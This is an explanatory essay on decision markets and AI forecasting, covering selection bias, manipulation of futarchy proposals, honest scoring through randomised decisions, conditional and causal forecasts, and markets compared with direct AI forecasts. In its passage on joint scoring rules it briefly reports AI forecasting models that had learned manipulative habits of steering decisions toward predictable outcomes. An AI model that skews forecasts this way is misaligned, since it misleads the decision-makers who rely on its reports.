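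Someone who had to choose a coin at the start should choose A, but a contract on B is worth more. If B turns out always to land heads, its price will rise to $1, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A and anyone who bought the B contract will get a refund. A buyer therefore either wins or gets her money back, so she should pay close to $1 for the contract even though B has only a 59% chance of heads.

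She shouldn't pay the full dollar, because the organiser might still flip the wrong coin. Hanson allows for this with an error rate α, which he assumes is the same whichever kind of coin B is. The price should then be

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α],

which is 96 cents when α is 5% and 93 cents when it is 10%.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, even though they all knew A was more likely to land heads.

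The high early price can do harm only if someone acts on it before the news arrives. If everyone waits, B costs either $1 or nothing by the close, and the market picks the right coin. The result is heads 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for choosing A at the start.

Dynomight's second version forces that to happen. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals what kind of coin B is, and any other number does nothing, so trading is as likely to end before the news as after it. In 200 such markets, about 100 would end before the news. If B had the higher price at that point, the organiser would flip it in all 100 and get about 59 heads. In the other 100, the organiser would flip B only in the 59 or so where it was always heads. That makes 118 heads from 159 flips, so B should sell for about 74 cents before the news. This is higher than A's price, so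 a market that ends early picks B, even though it is the worse coin.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. If coin A landed heads 70% of the time, B would still sell for 74 cents, and a market that ended early would pick B, whose chance of heads is 11 points lower. Over many runs, this market would get heads 73% of the time. Someone who used the news when it came, and otherwise chose A, would get heads 79% of the time. Always choosing A would give 70%, so even this badly biased market would do better than ignoring the news.

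### Price, then news, then decision

Hanson agrees that the prices in both examples are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He had raised the problem in a talk in October 1999. He replies that the bias arises only if three things happen in order: traders set a price, news arrives, and the news influences the decision. An institution can avoid this sequence in several ways.

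An institution can announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't allow for news that arrives later. It can also allow trading by people who know what the decision-makers know. If it doesn't know when it will have to decide, it can add "wait" as an option and run a new market before each possible decision. In the coin example, the choice each day would be to flip A now, flip B now or wait. A contract on flipping B now would be worth 59 cents, because no news could arrive before the flip.

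Hanson's fuller account, *Decision Selection Bias*, adds that the institution should measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just beforehand, to bring out news that might otherwise arrive during that period. It also argues that the problem is rare. Its main example is a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only a range of possibilities. Dismissal would be better on average, but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive. Hanson chose this example as a worst case and drew many others in which the bias doesn't change the answer. Those drawings show that the bias needn't reverse a decision, but can't show how often real boards resemble the worst case.

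Some institutions could meet his conditions. A foundation that awards grants once a year can fix the date, give traders the applications and make its decision minutes after trading stops. A company choosing between two suppliers could do much the same. AI traders make this easier because they can read new documents and update their forecasts quickly. Astral Codex Ten's forecast about the common cold took five minutes. If the oven's final hinge test came back on the morning of the board meeting, AI traders could update the price by lunchtime, when employees might not yet have read the result.

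The conditions are much harder to meet when a market only advises, because directors weigh its prices against everything else they know, some of which may not be in the prices. They could publish that information, but some of it will be secret. They could trade on it themselves, but a listed company would face the legal problems that kept Google's most sensitive goals out of its markets. Giving confidential papers to AI traders inside the firm is more practical, but it works only if the directors also disclose their real reasons, and a director who privately dislikes the oven's inventor is unlikely to write that down.

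The timing of many public decisions also depends on events. A health ministry can't say in advance when it will have to decide about closing schools. It could run a market every week on what would happen if it waited, but traders would then also have to forecast how well the ministry will choose later, because the value of waiting depends on that.

Letting the market decide keeps the directors' private reasons out of the decision, but critics doubt that it removes the bias. Suppose traders believe that the market approves launches mainly when the economy is strong. They will treat approval as a good sign and pay more for launch contracts. Anyone with good news about the economy will then buy launch contracts specifically, which makes approval more likely in good times and confirms the belief. The oven could win approval this way even if it slightly reduced profits. Nobody has measured how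 large this effect would be in practice. It should be strongest when traders hold different pieces of news, which is also when a market is most useful. Hanson concedes that theory alone cannot settle the question and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### A proposal that hides its best detail

Someone can also create the bias on purpose. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a proposer asks a DAO for $600,000 to run a growth campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange agrees to promote it and $100,000 if not. The exchange has a 20% chance of agreeing, and the proposer submits the plan before anyone knows. Its expected value is

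0.2 × $1.2 million + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000.

Each $300,000 change in value moves this DAO's token price by 1%. If approval were certain, the token would be worth about $0.991 in the pass market and $1.00 in the fail market, so the proposal would fall well short of the required 2% margin. But traders know that the DAO is more likely to approve the campaign if the exchange agrees. In that case the token would be worth $1.02, just enough for the proposal to pass without anyone overpaying for tokens.

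If the DAO approved the campaign only after the exchange agreed, it would gain $600,000. The harm comes when the high price leads the DAO to approve the campaign without the exchange. Averaged prices make that easier because they barely react to late bad news. However, sensible traders would foresee such approvals and pay less for the token. In this example the price only just reaches the margin, so any real chance of approval without the exchange would pull it below $1.02. The post's author accepts that this limits the bias but argues that it can't remove it completely.

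Informed traders may not correct the price either. They could profit from the bias, and add to it, by buying pass tokens cheaply and setting an automatic order to sell them just before the price reaches the passing margin.

The tactic also works for good proposals, whose backers have a reason to leave details uncertain until trading starts. A DAO could reject vague proposals, but someone would have to judge which ones were vague. The post also suggests deciding some proposals at random. In most cases, the DAO would cancel all the bets and follow the market. In the rest, it would let the bets stand and pass or reject the proposal at random. Traders could then make money only on the proposals decided at random, so good news about the exchange would no longer affect which bets counted.

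### Why honest prices need some randomness

Traders and forecasters can also profit by lying, a separate problem that randomness solves. Othman and Sandholm showed the incentive to lie in 2010 for a single expert whose pay depends on accuracy. In their example, repeated in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The decision-maker will take whichever option the expert says is more likely to succeed. Under a logarithmic score, an honest expert expects −0.69, because no event is harder to predict than one with a 50% chance. If the expert claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one and the expected score rises to −0.56. The expert has no stake in either option but prefers the more predictable one. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can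 fully prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

The same thing can happen in the oven market. Suppose the directors will choose whichever option has the higher price, and the last trader is an engineer. She agrees with the no-launch price of 55 cents but thinks the launch price should be 50 cents instead of 62. If she corrects only that price, the firm drops the oven, cancels her bet and pays her nothing. So she also pushes the no-launch price down to 49 cents, and the firm launches. It refunds her dishonest bet, and her honest one earns $2.97 on average with b = $100. The firm ends up with a 50% chance of success when it could have had 55%.

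Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found what it takes to remove this temptation. Every option must have some chance of selection, whatever the prices, and the organiser must divide each payout by that chance. If d is the chance that the firm picks an option and s is the score a trader would expect in an ordinary prediction market, the expected score is

d × (s/d) = s.

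It no longer depends on d, so a trader gains nothing by steering the decision. They also proved that the randomness is unavoidable, because if an option has no chance of being selected, nobody will check a forecast about it and a trader loses nothing by lying.

Suppose the firm follows the prices 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. The engineer's honest correction is now worth $2.97 on average whether or not the firm launches. Her false bet against the no-launch option counts only one time in 20, but at 20 times the stakes, so she loses an average of 72 cents on it. She therefore does best by telling the truth. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), she doesn't need to know the exact chances, as long as she trusts that every option has some chance of being chosen.

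Dividing by the chance of the decision also removes decision selection bias. If the directors launch 95% of the time when the retailer's order arrives and 5% of the time when it doesn't, each launch without an order counts 20 times, which makes up for how rare those launches are. The launch contract is then worth 55 cents, which matches the true chance if the firm launches regardless of the order.

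The firm might avoid randomizing its decision by asking only for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert. In effect, the firm gives the expert a stake in the result. It learns which option the expert considers best, but it gets no reliable probabilities and can't pool what several people know.

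Hudson offers another method that suits AI forecasters. Two or more forecast every option, and each is scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the firm towards a predictable option no longer helps, because it makes the question easier for all the forecasters. If one forecaster gives the better option a 20% chance when the true chance is 50%, an honest rival scores higher. With this scoring, the firm can always take the best option. In small experiments, training AI models with this kind of score also removed manipulative habits they had already learned.

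The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. Competition removes a reason to lie, but it can't correct errors that the forecasters share. Even with competition, a truthful conditional forecast can reflect the effect of the retailer's order instead of the oven's effect.

### What randomising would cost

AI can cut one of the costs of randomising. Dividing payouts by a small chance multiplies the sponsor's reserve. To reward a trader for correcting a ten-point error, the sponsor would need these amounts:

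| Cost of the trader's research | Option certain to be chosen | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $275 | $5,500 | $27,500 |
| 10 cents | $3.44 | $69 | $344 |

With forecasts at 10 cents, even a small firm could afford the reserve.

AI does not solve the other problem with random decision rules, which is that the firm sometimes has to choose an option it believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes this as a main drawback of such rules and proposes paying experts to forecast a stand-in for the real result, so that the firm can always take the option that looks best. The method borrows from systems that score people against their peers' reports.

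For small decisions, choosing badly costs little. Suppose the kitchen firm makes 1,000 small choices a year, such as which photograph to put first on a product page, and the better option is worth $200 more each time. If it tosses a coin in 2% of cases, it will pick the worse option about ten extra times and lose $2,000. If the forecasts help it choose correctly in 100 more cases, it gains $20,000. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets of roughly this kind, in which software agents with different information learned from many repeated choices.

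But these are also the decisions for which a firm needs forecasts least, because it can show each photograph to half its customers and count the sales. Forecasts would help mainly when the firm has to choose which options to test, or when it has too few customers for a test to give a clear result.

Randomising is much harder to justify for a choice like the oven launch. If a wrong launch would lose $5 million, a 1% chance of making one costs $50,000 on average, far more than the forecasts cost. The directors would also have to carry out the random choice. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who runs a market to choose between two software developers and must sometimes hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to ignore the random choice, they lose the incentive to be honest.

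Hanson has suggested ways to randomize less often. In one, a government rolls two dice and flips a coin to decide only if both show a one. Traders bet on what would happen in that case. The government would pick the option it thinks worse only one time in 72. But the bets would rarely count, so unless the government also multiplies the payouts, the project manager who lost $3.09 on average by raising the launch price would lose only about 4 cents. Multiplying the bets by 72 restores the $3.09 average loss, but the manager's $28.09 purchase then requires a deposit of about $2,000, as does an honest trader's bet of the same size.

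*Decision Selection Bias* describes another version, in which the institution rejects at random 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. This is less alarming than adopting bad policies at random, because doing nothing is usually safe. A reader asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections. They probably would, because if half of all proposals would otherwise pass, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, so a contract covering every rejection would mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

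### Asking an AI forecaster directly

An AI forecaster doesn't need a payout to answer a question, so a firm can skip the market and ask the AI what effect the oven would have. Companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already let customers add conditions to a question. It is less clear how good the answers are. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the conditional questions.

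The models have improved since then, and the experts Alexander spoke to expect conditional forecasting to get better gradually. In November 2026, they thought AI was still worse at it than the best superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The Institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months. Until then, AI's good results on ordinary questions are only indirect evidence of how well it makes conditional forecasts.

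A firm comparing two options also needs the difference between two forecasts, which can be less accurate than either forecast. If separate forecasts of the launch and no-launch options are each off by about ten percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, the difference will be off by about 14 points, twice the oven's seven-point advantage. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts both options together and gives one explanation for both. Errors shared by the two forecasts cancel out in the difference, so if this approach raised the correlation between the errors to 0.9, the difference would be off by only about 4.5 points.

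Forecasting the branches together still doesn't show that the decision would cause the difference between them. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports Claude Opus 5's estimates of the chance of an AI accident causing more than $1 billion in damage. The estimate was 62% if the United States paused the training of advanced AI by law before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model had put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and its reasoning was that Congress would act so quickly only after some great shock, which would explain both the law and the damage. The conditional forecast was sensible, but it was worse than useless as advice, because a policymaker might conclude from it that a pause would make such an accident nearly eight times as likely.

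One remedy is to ask about the common causes separately. For the oven, the forecaster would estimate the chance of hitting the target with and without a launch, first assuming that the retailer orders and then assuming that it doesn't. The firm would combine the answers using

P(target | do(launch)) = Σ P(target | launch, z) × P(z),

where z stands for each possible state of the retailer's order. That gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%, for a launch, and the same for no launch. The oven's imaginary advantage disappears.

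Alexander points out that AI makes this practical with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which no human forecaster would work through. At 10 cents per forecast, covering them all would cost about $100 per option. He reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

The method depends on choosing the right factors. The bias remains if the firm leaves out a common cause, and including something that the launch itself would change can hide a real effect. For example, the oven might hurt profits by taking marketing money from other products, and a forecast that held spending on those products fixed would miss that harm. Some combinations of factors and decisions will also never occur. If the directors won't launch without the order, no result will show whether the forecast for a launch without it was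 right.

FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. For its "decision forecasts", it tells the AI to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and able to influence a choice that is about to be made. The AI must treat each option as a separate hypothetical and include other people's reactions, such as funders following an early donor. The experts Alexander consulted weren't enthusiastic about simply telling an AI to answer the causal question, and FutureSearch's method is close to that. FutureSearch claims only that the method works when a single person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant context, and the decision is close and hard to reverse.

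Two of these conditions resemble Hanson's. A decision that will be made soon leaves little time for news, and a decision-maker who supplies the context leaves the forecaster less to infer from the choice. Grants fit well when one funder decides with the application in hand and can't easily get the money back. The oven fits less well because a board is choosing, so the forecaster may start working out what would make its members agree instead of what the launch would do. A law that must pass a divided legislature fits even less well, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the problem in its own example, the pause. FutureSearch also has limited evidence that the method works, because it judged the forecasts by their reasoning and its published track record covers ordinary questions.

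### Scoring forecasts of cause and effect

A firm can observe the outcome of only the option it chooses. If it launches the oven and hits its target, it can score the 62% forecast for a launch, but it will never know whether it would have hit the target anyway. Two forecasters could both have given 62% for a launch and received the same Brier score, even if one said that the oven added seven percentage points and the other said that it took away seven. More launches wouldn't show which of them was right if the directors always launched under the same favourable conditions.

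A model can predict well without knowing what causes the results, even when the data come from experiments. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested this by using the records of 7,207 medical trials to compare language models' predictions with and without the treatment named. When the treatment was hidden, a large model's skill score fell from 0.570 to 0.462, so it kept about four-fifths of its skill. It could have inferred a lot from the type of patient and the result being measured. The drop suggests that the model knew something about what treatments do, although it may have seen some of the results in training.

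Randomised trials allow a direct test because they assign treatment at random, so the difference between the groups estimates its effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The models couldn't search the web, and Vivalt used only results that first became public after each model's training data ended. After checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

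The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If sales at the kitchen firm's shops typically varied by 100 ovens, that would be an error of about five ovens. Small errors come easily when most effects are small, so the comparison with simple guesses matters more:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
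| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always no effect | 0.040 |

Some of the model's remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies. Its forecast ranges were about as wide as they should have been, and it was less accurate on effects it marked as uncertain. These results are the best evidence so far that AI can forecast what an action would cause. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer, which supports FutureSearch's advice to supply plenty of context.

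The trial results were in some respects easier to forecast than the effects of launching the oven. A trial tests a precisely described treatment on many people, often after similar trials elsewhere, while the firm will launch this oven only once. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns that much of the accuracy of models trained on experiments comes from families of closely related studies, and that these models may exaggerate the size of an effect even when they predict the main results correctly. Such exaggeration is a serious problem for the firm because it has to decide whether the effect is worth the cost.

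In a simulated world, researchers can see what happens both with and without a decision. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. A forecaster receives a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future, and the software then continues the game. Because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, they can measure what the change caused. They can also ask the same forecaster ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game and see how much accuracy drops from one kind to the next.

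Freeciv is much simpler than an economy, and skill at the game may not carry over to kitchen appliances. Alexander argues only that the drop in performance from ordinary questions to causal ones may be similar in the game and the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. That assumption is untested, so finding a weakness in the game is more convincing than finding none.

The kitchen firm could run a more relevant test of its own. Before a national launch, it could sell the oven in ten randomly chosen cities and compare total sales of all its products there with those in ten other cities. It would ask the AI beforehand to predict the difference, then score the prediction. Repeating this with other products would show whether the AI tends to exaggerate. The comparison would account for sales that the oven took from the firm's older models, but not for company-wide costs such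 as the engineers' time.

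## What would a market add to good AI forecasts?

The kitchen firm could skip the market and put its question to five AI forecasters from different companies, once assuming a launch and once assuming none, then average the answers for each case. The ten forecasts would cost $80 at $8 each and take a few minutes. The firm would avoid subsidies, cancelled bets and random launches.

If AI forecasts are already accurate, a market is worth running only if it supplies something they lack. An institution could use past Brier scores to give the better forecasters more weight without a market.

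### The case for just asking

| | Averaged AI forecasts | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The forecasts | The traders' research, a reserve, and staff time to settle the contracts |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes with AI traders, days if employees are to take part |
| Explanation | Reasons and sources with each forecast | A price, plus whatever traders choose to write |
| Scoring | Every forecaster answers every question, so their records are easy to compare | Profits depend on timing and odds as well as accuracy |
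| Openness to challenge | Whoever runs the system decides which objections count | Anyone allowed to trade can move the price |

The explanation that comes with a forecast may matter most to the directors. When Astral Codex Ten bought a forecast about the common cold, it came with 212 sources and several reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds. If a forecast for the oven assumed that steel would get cheaper, a director who knew better could discount it. A market price of 62 cents doesn't show her what the traders assumed. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its number, so a persuasive explanation is only weak evidence that the number is right.

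Schwarz, the head of FutureSearch, predicts in Asterisk (2026) that most people would prefer an answer from Claude to a Polymarket price, even if Claude's answer were less accurate. He argues that people want background and to ask follow-up questions, and that a chatbot can also help them plan what to do. He sells AI forecasts, but his argument doesn't depend on those forecasts being better than the market's.

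Asking directly also avoids arguments over wording. The Astral Codex Ten blogger complains that bettors exploit gaps between a contract's terms and what the person asking meant. Bettors in a market on the oven might have to allow for the chance that accountants move a large cost into the following year. The directors could tell an AI forecaster to ignore such tricks. They could even ask a question too vague for a contract, such as whether the launch would be good for the firm over the next decade, but nobody could score the answer.

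### Direct forecasts against market prices

Superforecasters give probabilities directly, so their record against betting markets is a rough guide to what good AI forecasters might achieve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two on 16 races, using forecasts and prices from the day before the election. The superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101. Good Judgment assumed that Mary Peltola would win Alaska, which was still counting votes. Lars Hanson's Newsweek article *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026) reports that she did.

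The Iowa race accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. Superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the gap would have been about 0.004 instead of 0.015. Superforecasters were also more confident about the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan, so much of their lead may come from leaning towards the Democrats in a single election where that turned out to be correct. Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters, who could also look up Polymarket's prices.

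Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on interest rate decisions by four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, superforecasters' scores averaged 0.135 and Polymarket's averaged 0.159. This is weaker evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would provide, because forecasts for the same meeting are nearly the same from one day to the next.

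Markets have beaten other experts. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes research on predicting whether companies' earnings would exceed analysts' forecasts. A day before the earnings announcements, Polymarket was right 78% of the time and the analysts 62%.

A market can also improve a forecast without being more accurate than it, as long as the two make different mistakes. In *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, Rossbach (2026) averaged market prices with a statistical model based on polls and other political data. Ninety days before the 2022 and 2024 elections, averaging the two cut the model's Brier score by 28%. The day before the elections, averaging made the forecasts worse in 2022 and hardly changed them in 2024. The early gains were larger in close races and in races with few polls.

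In 2026, by contrast, markets were no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near the end, when the forecasts and polls had become stale, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that his model beat the markets over the whole campaign and lost to them on individual races only in the final days. Both studies suggest that prices help most when polls are scarce or out of date.

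How much a market price adds to an AI forecast depends on how good the market is. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues found that their system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097 (lower is better). Combining them gave 0.079, so the price added nothing. On a second set of questions, drawn from more liquid markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, and a combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone.

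*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain from combining AI forecasts with market prices to predict which words executives will use on earnings calls. However, Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that general-purpose models added almost no information to a liquid market's price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round that could be checked. Specialised AI forecasters may also add more.

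These markets all had outside bettors, and less popular markets can be inaccurate. Schwarz reports that Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave German cases a 3% chance of passing 35,000, and they did pass it. A market on the oven would attract no outside bettors, so anything it added to the AI forecasts would have to come from the firm's own staff.

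### Who makes a price accurate?

Gomez-Cram and three colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. To separate skill from luck, they compared each account's profit with what it would have earned if the direction of its bets had been random. About 3% of accounts counted as skilled winners, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they took more than 30% of the gains. These traders reacted to news first and moved prices towards the correct outcome. The rest did most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and the skilled minority profited from their losses.

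If so few traders do the useful work, an institution could find them and pay them directly, without needing a crowd. A market is one way to find them, but public contests already show which AI forecasters are good.

Most of the skilled minority don't seem to be insiders. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), the same research identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. Even if all of them were among the skilled winners, they would make up less than 4% of that group. They could still have affected prices more than their number suggests, since one well-placed insider can move a price a lot.

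Akey, Grégoire and colleagues doubt that profits reveal forecasting skill. They analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while losing traders accepted the prices on offer. Traders who had a good month were only modestly likely to have another the next month, and even that pattern may be due to which traders stayed in the sample. The researchers think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' profits.

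Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes a study by Joshua Della Vedova in which automated traders earned $133 million while picking winners about half the time. Della Vedova attributes the profits to early, patient trading rather than better forecasts. The win rate alone would not show this, because winning half of one's bets can take skill if the bets were cheap.

These studies give different reasons why some traders win, but none suggests that secret information is the main one. Winners on public questions mostly do fast, careful work that an AI forecaster can also do. The argument for a market is stronger when the important facts aren't public, as with the oven's faulty hinge.

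### What employees know

Even if the firm gave the AI forecasters its laboratory reports, sales records and emails, they would miss whatever nobody had written down. A saleswoman may sense that a retailer's buyer is only being polite, but never put that in an email. An engineer may suspect that a supplier is in trouble because its staff have stopped returning calls. People also keep some facts out of the records deliberately.

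A market gives employees only a small reason to reveal such things. Suppose the launch price is 62 cents and an engineer knows that the hinge problem cuts the chance of success to 40%. If b = $100 and the launch is certain to go ahead, she can expect to gain about $10 by correcting the price. Few people would risk annoying a manager for $10, and she wouldn't earn that much if her bet persuaded the directors to drop the oven.

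The firm could simply ask her. An AI could interview 50 employees about the oven, promise not to name them, and pass their answers to the forecasters. Interviews would take employees less time than trading, and the firm could pay for useful answers whatever the directors decided. But employees would have to trust the promise of anonymity, and some would use the interview to promote or attack the project without risking anything.

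Another proposal is to give each employee a personal AI agent that bets for her. The agent would read what she writes, perhaps listen to some of her conversations, and make many small bets, updating them as her views changed. If it couldn't tell how strongly she believed something, it would ask her. She would spend almost no time trading, and over the years the results would show which employees' judgement was worth following.

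But if the firm can already read the same emails, a single AI forecaster could read them all, and no personal agents would be needed. An agent adds something only if it learns things the firm can't see, such as what people say in private, and its owner lets it bet on them. She might well refuse, because if only three people know about the hinge and the launch price suddenly falls, the project manager has few people to suspect. Employees might also speak less freely around a colleague whose agent was listening. Nobody seems to have tested whether such agents would reveal more information than they suppressed.

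### When insiders get paid

Paying for private information can also encourage people to misuse it. In 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, brought a case alleging that a soldier used classified intelligence to bet on a Polymarket contract about Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (cited in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*).

Such a bet can also leak the secret it is based on. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identifies 152 suspicious accounts in Polymarket's military markets. It warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, so can foreign armies and intelligence agencies. A rival could likewise learn about the hinge from a falling price in a public market on the oven. A private market for staff would mostly avoid this, as long as nobody passed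 the prices on.

Even a private market could reward people for keeping quiet. An engineer who found the hinge problem in December might say nothing until the market opened in January, so she could bet on it first. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Whether a project will ship on time is the same kind of question, and the people who know most about it can often change the outcome.

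Macey and Enriques (2026), two law professors, would let people trade on information they hold lawfully but keep the most dangerous contracts off exchanges. These are contracts on detailed outcomes that traders can influence, and on events that give people strong reasons to do harm or disclose confidential information. A firm could apply a similar rule by running markets on things its staff know about but can't easily change, such as a retailer's orders, and excluding deadlines that staff control.

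### Betting against the forecast

Suppose all five AI forecasters are too optimistic about the oven and an engineer can see why. If the firm only averages their forecasts, she has to persuade whoever runs the system to change the result. In a market, she can bet against them without anyone's approval. The risk of losing her bet discourages empty objections, and if she keeps being right, she will have more to bet later.

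The firm could get part of that benefit without a market by letting anyone submit evidence and rerunning the forecasts, which it could afford to do many times at $8 each. But people would risk no money by submitting a claim, and fabricated articles easily mislead AI forecasters. The project manager, for example, could submit a glowing report from a friendly retailer. In a market, the engineer's bet would move the price even if her evidence didn't change any AI's forecast.

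However, money is a crude way to decide who gets more influence. Della Vedova's automated traders grew rich without being especially good at picking winners, and a new employee who forecasts well still starts with no winnings. A firm can instead ask everyone for probabilities, measure their accuracy, and give more weight to the more accurate forecasters.

More money in a market doesn't reliably make its price more accurate. For his Asterisk essay, Schwarz examined Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects he considered potentially useful. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, the more heavily traded ones tended to be more accurate. He found no clear relationship between trading volume and accuracy in shorter markets. He suspects that some of the most heavily traded markets attract badly informed bettors, or only a few people staking thousands of dollars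 each.

Challengers may not need to risk money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026), who has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, argues that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the claim that markets need real money. He wrote after scandals in the big markets over threats to journalists and manipulated temperature readings, and employees playing for points would have less reason to do such things. But the forecasts in Optimism's play-money contest were poor, so a firm would still have to check that its employees took the points seriously.

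### Who controls the answer

A firm that relies on one AI forecaster also relies on the company that supplies it. The supplier might change the model without warning, or have an interest in the answer. For example, FutureSearch's forecast about a pause in AI training came from a model made by Anthropic, and a pause would restrict Anthropic's work. Nothing suggests that this affected the forecast, but a legislator would have good reason to want forecasts from other sources too.

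Buying forecasts from several suppliers solves only part of the problem, because somebody still chooses the suppliers, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their answers. A project manager with that job could try several sets of instructions and show the directors the most favourable forecast. In an open market, a forecaster the manager didn't choose can bet against that forecast.

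Markets also have people in charge, who choose the questions, set the subsidy and decide who won. If most of the traders run on the same model, that model's supplier has a large influence on the price too. A market's independence is therefore most valuable when the people affected don't trust whoever would otherwise choose the forecasters. MetaDAO's investors, for example, might not accept a forecast that the project's founders had paid for. The kitchen firm's directors are choosing for themselves, so they can ask for a second opinion.

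### Running both

A firm with 200 questions a year could buy AI forecasts on all of them and open staff markets on 20. An automated market maker would suit these small markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets with an automated market maker (LMSR) were more accurate than markets that matched buyers with sellers.

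Each market could open at the AI forecast instead of at 50 cents. For a forecast of 62% and b = $100, this raises the firm's greatest possible loss from about $69 to $97, but the firm's average loss then measures how much the staff improved on the AI forecasts.

This measurement would take years. Suppose staff always correct the price from 50 to 60 cents when 60% is right. The firm would lose about $2 a question on average, but individual results would vary by about $20, so it would need nearly 400 settled questions to clearly distinguish the average loss from luck. If every correction were as large as the engineer's, from 62 to 40 cents, about 80 questions would be enough, which would still take four years at 20 markets a year. The firm would learn faster by asking employees for their reasons whenever they moved a price far from the AI forecast.

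It should pick some of the 20 questions at random. If managers picked them all, the most sensitive projects might never get a market. The rest could be questions where the AI forecasters disagree, or where employees probably know something that isn't in the documents.

The firm could also hide the AI forecast from traders and combine it with the market price afterwards. If the AI got a third of the weight, as in the liquid markets that Alur and colleagues studied, an AI forecast of 62% and a market price of 50 cents would combine to give 54%. That weight may be wrong for a small staff market, so the firm would have to adjust it as results came in. This method works only if traders haven't seen the forecast. Otherwise the price may already include it, and the firm would count it twice.

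For the oven, staff markets might work best on facts that the firm will learn whatever it decides. One contract could pay out if the hinge survives 20,000 openings in a test before the end of January. The firm would give the contract's price to the AI forecasters, which would estimate profits with and without a launch. Employees would bet on something they understand, and the directors' choice wouldn't cancel their bets. Someone outside the engineering team would have to run the test.

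## Would institutions act on AI forecasts?

The kitchen firm's directors could receive accurate forecasts for both options and still make the same decision they would have made without them. Something similar happened at American intelligence agencies, which ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. In it, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, betting points instead of money. The forecasts proved more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but one insider estimated that analysts cited them in only 10 to 20 finished reports while the market ran.

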